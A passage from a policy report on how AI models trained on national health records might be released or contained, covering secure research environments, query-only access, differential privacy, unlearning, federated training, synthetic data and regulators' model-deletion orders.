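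These tests also need held-out patients, so under the 2022 recommendations, environments should keep back some records that researchers never see. A developer who wants to train on a national dataset of everybody in England would have to leave some people out.

### Sending out findings instead

Some environments do not release models at all. Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* lets researchers train a model inside the environment, apply it to other patients there and take out the resulting statistics, but excludes projects whose aim is to export the model. UK LLC also forbids exporting models, because details about participants may be embedded in the weights. In December 2025 researchers could still apply to bring in a model trained elsewhere, but by May 2026 UK LLC had banned that too (UK LLC, 2026), so nobody there can adapt an existing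 language model as the Foresight team did with Llama 2.

The argument for exporting only findings is that the data controller stays in charge. If permission ends, there is only one copy of the model to delete, as is still the case with Foresight. Nobody has to prove that the weights are anonymous, and outsiders cannot run new attacks on them. Published findings, such as that a cheap blood test predicts a complication, can still help patients everywhere.

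But a hospital needs the model itself, not just a finding, to calculate Mrs Hall's risk of a stroke, and other scientists need it to check the result. Keeping the work inside a secure environment is also expensive. *NHS Secure Data Environments, University Compute Infrastructure, and the UK's International Competitiveness*, a briefing that favours university computers, reports that most regional NHS environments lack the hardware for modern AI, and that the hardware they do have costs four to ten times as much as university capacity. Another DARE UK project has begun to tackle this by building secure areas on two national supercomputers, Dawn and Isambard-AI.

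A compromise is to keep the model's weights inside the research environment and let hospitals query the model from outside. A hospital would send in a patient's history and get back a risk score. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of restricted access among 28 recommendations and sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. An attacker can still learn from repeated queries, so the 2022 recommendations call for limits on queries and for an outsider to test those limits. The environment would also have to handle live patients' data reliably and around the clock, which research systems weren't built to do. For a national model trained on coded records, this still looks like the best option currently available, since it gives hospitals most of the benefit and can be switched off.

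### Differential privacy

Output checks look for leaks after training. *Differential privacy* limits them in advance by adding random noise, so that no single record can change the result very much. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, give the standard definition. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set of possible results *O*,

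Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + δ.

The guarantee is that any model that training produces would have been almost as likely if Mrs Hall's record had been different. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close the two likelihoods must be, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the guarantee fails, and developers often set it near one divided by the number of records.

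*Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare* (2026) uses an example to show what ε can mean in money. A patient has a heart condition that adds 2 percentage points to her risk of a stroke. A stroke costs $30,000, so an insurer who knew about the condition would charge her $600 more. If the insurer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that she has it, the extra premium is $6. Even if the insurer knows everybody else's record, a model trained with ε = 1 can multiply the odds by at most e, or about 2.7. That can raise the insurer's estimate to about 2.7% and the extra premium to $16. With ε = 8, the odds can grow nearly 3,000-fold, raising the estimate to as much as 97% and the extra premium to $581.

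The guarantee doesn't cover what the model reveals about people in general. If the model shows that heavy smokers often have the condition, the insurer can charge every heavy smoker more, including those who opted out. The guarantee is also weaker for groups, because ε adds up across their members. If the data includes the records of all four members of a family, their combined ε is four times that of one person.

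During training, developers apply differential privacy by capping how far any one record can push the weights and then adding noise to the total. The strength of the protection depends on what counts as one record. Foresight's data contain roughly 160 events per person. If the noise protects a single event at a strict ε of 0.1, it protects a patient's whole history only at 160 × 0.1 = 16, which allows an observer's odds of inferring that the patient's history was in the data to grow almost nine million-fold. Knolle and colleagues point out that one patient's records resemble each other over time, which is how a memorised old record can affect later predictions. The cap therefore has to apply to everything a patient contributed. People with the longest histories, who are often the sickest, then have the most to lose, because the cap discards more of what the model could have learned from them.

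The measured loss of accuracy depends heavily on ε. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a heart-risk model that did no better than guessing when ε was below 1, so its developers chose about 13.4. *Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems* (2025) reports tests that added noise to the data instead of to the training process. The table shows the results alongside the highest confidence that an attacker who starts at 50:50 could reach under the guarantee.

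| ε | Attacker's highest possible confidence | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | Random forest: 57.6% accuracy, varying widely between runs |
| Below 1 | Up to 73% | Heart-risk model: about chance |
| 2 | 88% | Random forest: above 79% |
| 10 | 99.995% | Random forest: 83.2% |
| 13.4 | 99.9998% | Heart-risk team's choice |

Differential privacy gives almost no formal guarantee at the settings that keep models useful. The heart-risk team replies that it only needed to stop a central server from reconstructing patients' data, and that Apple and the US Census Bureau have used ε values of about 8 and 17. That is a fair defence of a particular system, and real attackers usually learn much less than the worst case allows. But a health ministry couldn't tell patients that the formal guarantee is enough to protect them at ε = 13.4. It would have to rely on attack tests as well.

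Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 medical studies and found that strong privacy protection can preserve accuracy on well-structured images but often causes severe losses on more complex data and on groups with few patients. Most of the studies didn't check which groups lost accuracy. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a model for high blood pressure in which strict privacy settings worsened predictions more for people without the condition than for people with it. Both models in the table make only one kind of prediction, whereas a patient-timeline model has to learn thousands of rare events, so it would probably lose more accuracy at the same ε.

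### Taking a patient out

Full retraining is the sure way to remove a patient's influence, but nobody could afford to retrain a large model after every withdrawal.

*Sharded training* reduces the work of retraining. The developer splits the patients at random into, say, 20 groups called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the 20 predictions by averaging or voting. Each patient influences only one model, so if Mrs Hall withdraws, the developer retrains only the model for her shard, which repeats 5% of the work.

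Retraining only the affected shards saves less as more people withdraw. The chance that 10 random withdrawals all miss a given shard is (19/20)<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. So on average they affect about 8 of the 20 shards, and the developer repeats 40% of the training. A thousand withdrawals affect every shard, and nothing is saved. In June 2021 more than a million people in England registered an opt-out within weeks. At that scale it makes more sense to collect withdrawals and retrain once or twice a year.

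Sharding also reduces accuracy, because each model is trained on a twentieth of the patients. If 200 people in the country have a rare disease, each model is trained on about 10 of them. This removes much of the benefit of using national data.

Both methods need the other patients' records, which a developer in the European Health Data Space loses within six months after the permit expires. After that, nobody can retrain the model with Mrs Hall's records left out, and the only certain way to remove her influence is to delete the model.

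*Approximate unlearning* is meant to avoid all this by adjusting the finished weights. A developer might, for example, train the model in reverse on the chosen records until it predicts them no better than records it has never seen. This is quick, but it has done poorly in tests. Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly forgotten material from language models, either by training the model a little more on related text or by storing the weights at lower precision, which many users do to save memory. In these cases unlearning had stopped the model from showing the information but had left much of it in the weights. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that filters on a model's output have the same weakness, because they remove nothing from the weights and a persistent user may get round them.

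Unlearning can even expose the person who withdrew. Statisticians have long worried about *differencing*, which is comparing two results that differ by one person to work out what that person contributed. Anyone with copies of a model from before and after an unlearning request can try this.

European law mostly avoids the problem, because an opt-out affects only later permits. Misek and colleagues explain that the contents of an existing project's environment stay unchanged because the results would otherwise be impossible to check. That is a good reason to keep a dataset fixed while a study runs, but a weaker reason to keep using a model for ten years after a patient has objected. Patients can still object separately under the GDPR, but Misek and colleagues say that neither objection automatically triggers the other, so a patient who wants both has to know that there are two.

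A ministry could go beyond what the law requires by issuing short permits and having the developer retrain on a fresh extract at each renewal. The next version would then exclude the data of everyone who had opted out in the meantime, without unlearning. The ministry would also have to withdraw the old version, which is easy only if the weights have stayed in one place.

### Training without moving records, and artificial records

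In *federated training*, each hospital or country trains the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights, not the records, to a coordinator, who combines them. According to the DARE UK presentation, SAIL, the Welsh health databank, compared ways of working with other environments and judged federated training less risky than copying records into a temporary shared environment. The approach required extensive legal work, for which SAIL reviewed 120 of its policies and drafted an agreement with 18 schedules and a right of veto for the data owners.

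Federated training preserves limits on where records go and makes it easy for an institution to refuse the next round, but it does little to enforce other limits on data use. The finished model may have memorised patient data, like a centrally trained one, and the changes sent to the coordinator can also leak information, so the 2022 recommendations include testing the final model. Whether a partner may use that model commercially depends entirely on the agreement, and the weights still reflect the data of patients who later withdraw.

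*Synthetic data* are artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones. Developers can use them to write and test software without seeing patients' records, and losing a laptop that holds only synthetic records does not lose any actual patient files. But the generator learned from real people's records and may reproduce some of them, so the recommendations are to keep treating synthetic data as personal data. The greater danger may be to purpose limitation. If a recipient treats the artificial records as anonymous, the agreement on the originals seems to no longer apply, and a company could use the artificial records to train a product that the health service would never have approved.

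### Orders to delete models

If the other methods fail, a regulator can order a company to destroy the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done this several times. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. In 2022 it ordered the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy any algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from young children without their parents' permission. This case is the closest of these to health records, although the data came from an app, not a government.

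American regulators can issue these orders without deciding whether the weights contain personal data. The company loses the model because it trained it on data it had no right to use that way. European regulators can also order a model's erasure, but their decision depends much more on whether the weights are anonymous. The American approach is easier to enforce and probably deters more, because a company risks losing its product as well as paying a fine.

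It is much less clear whether deletion reaches copies. Everalbum had to swear in writing that it had destroyed its models, but nothing in the order shows that anyone outside the company searched for other copies. A customer who already has the weights is not a party to such an order. In 2023 the FTC went further with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition on shoppers, and required it to instruct third parties to delete the images and the algorithms built from them. That works only if the company knows who those third parties are. Under the 2022 recommendations, registers of data use would list each model trained on health records, with details of its release, so that a health service would at least know where to send a deletion instruction.
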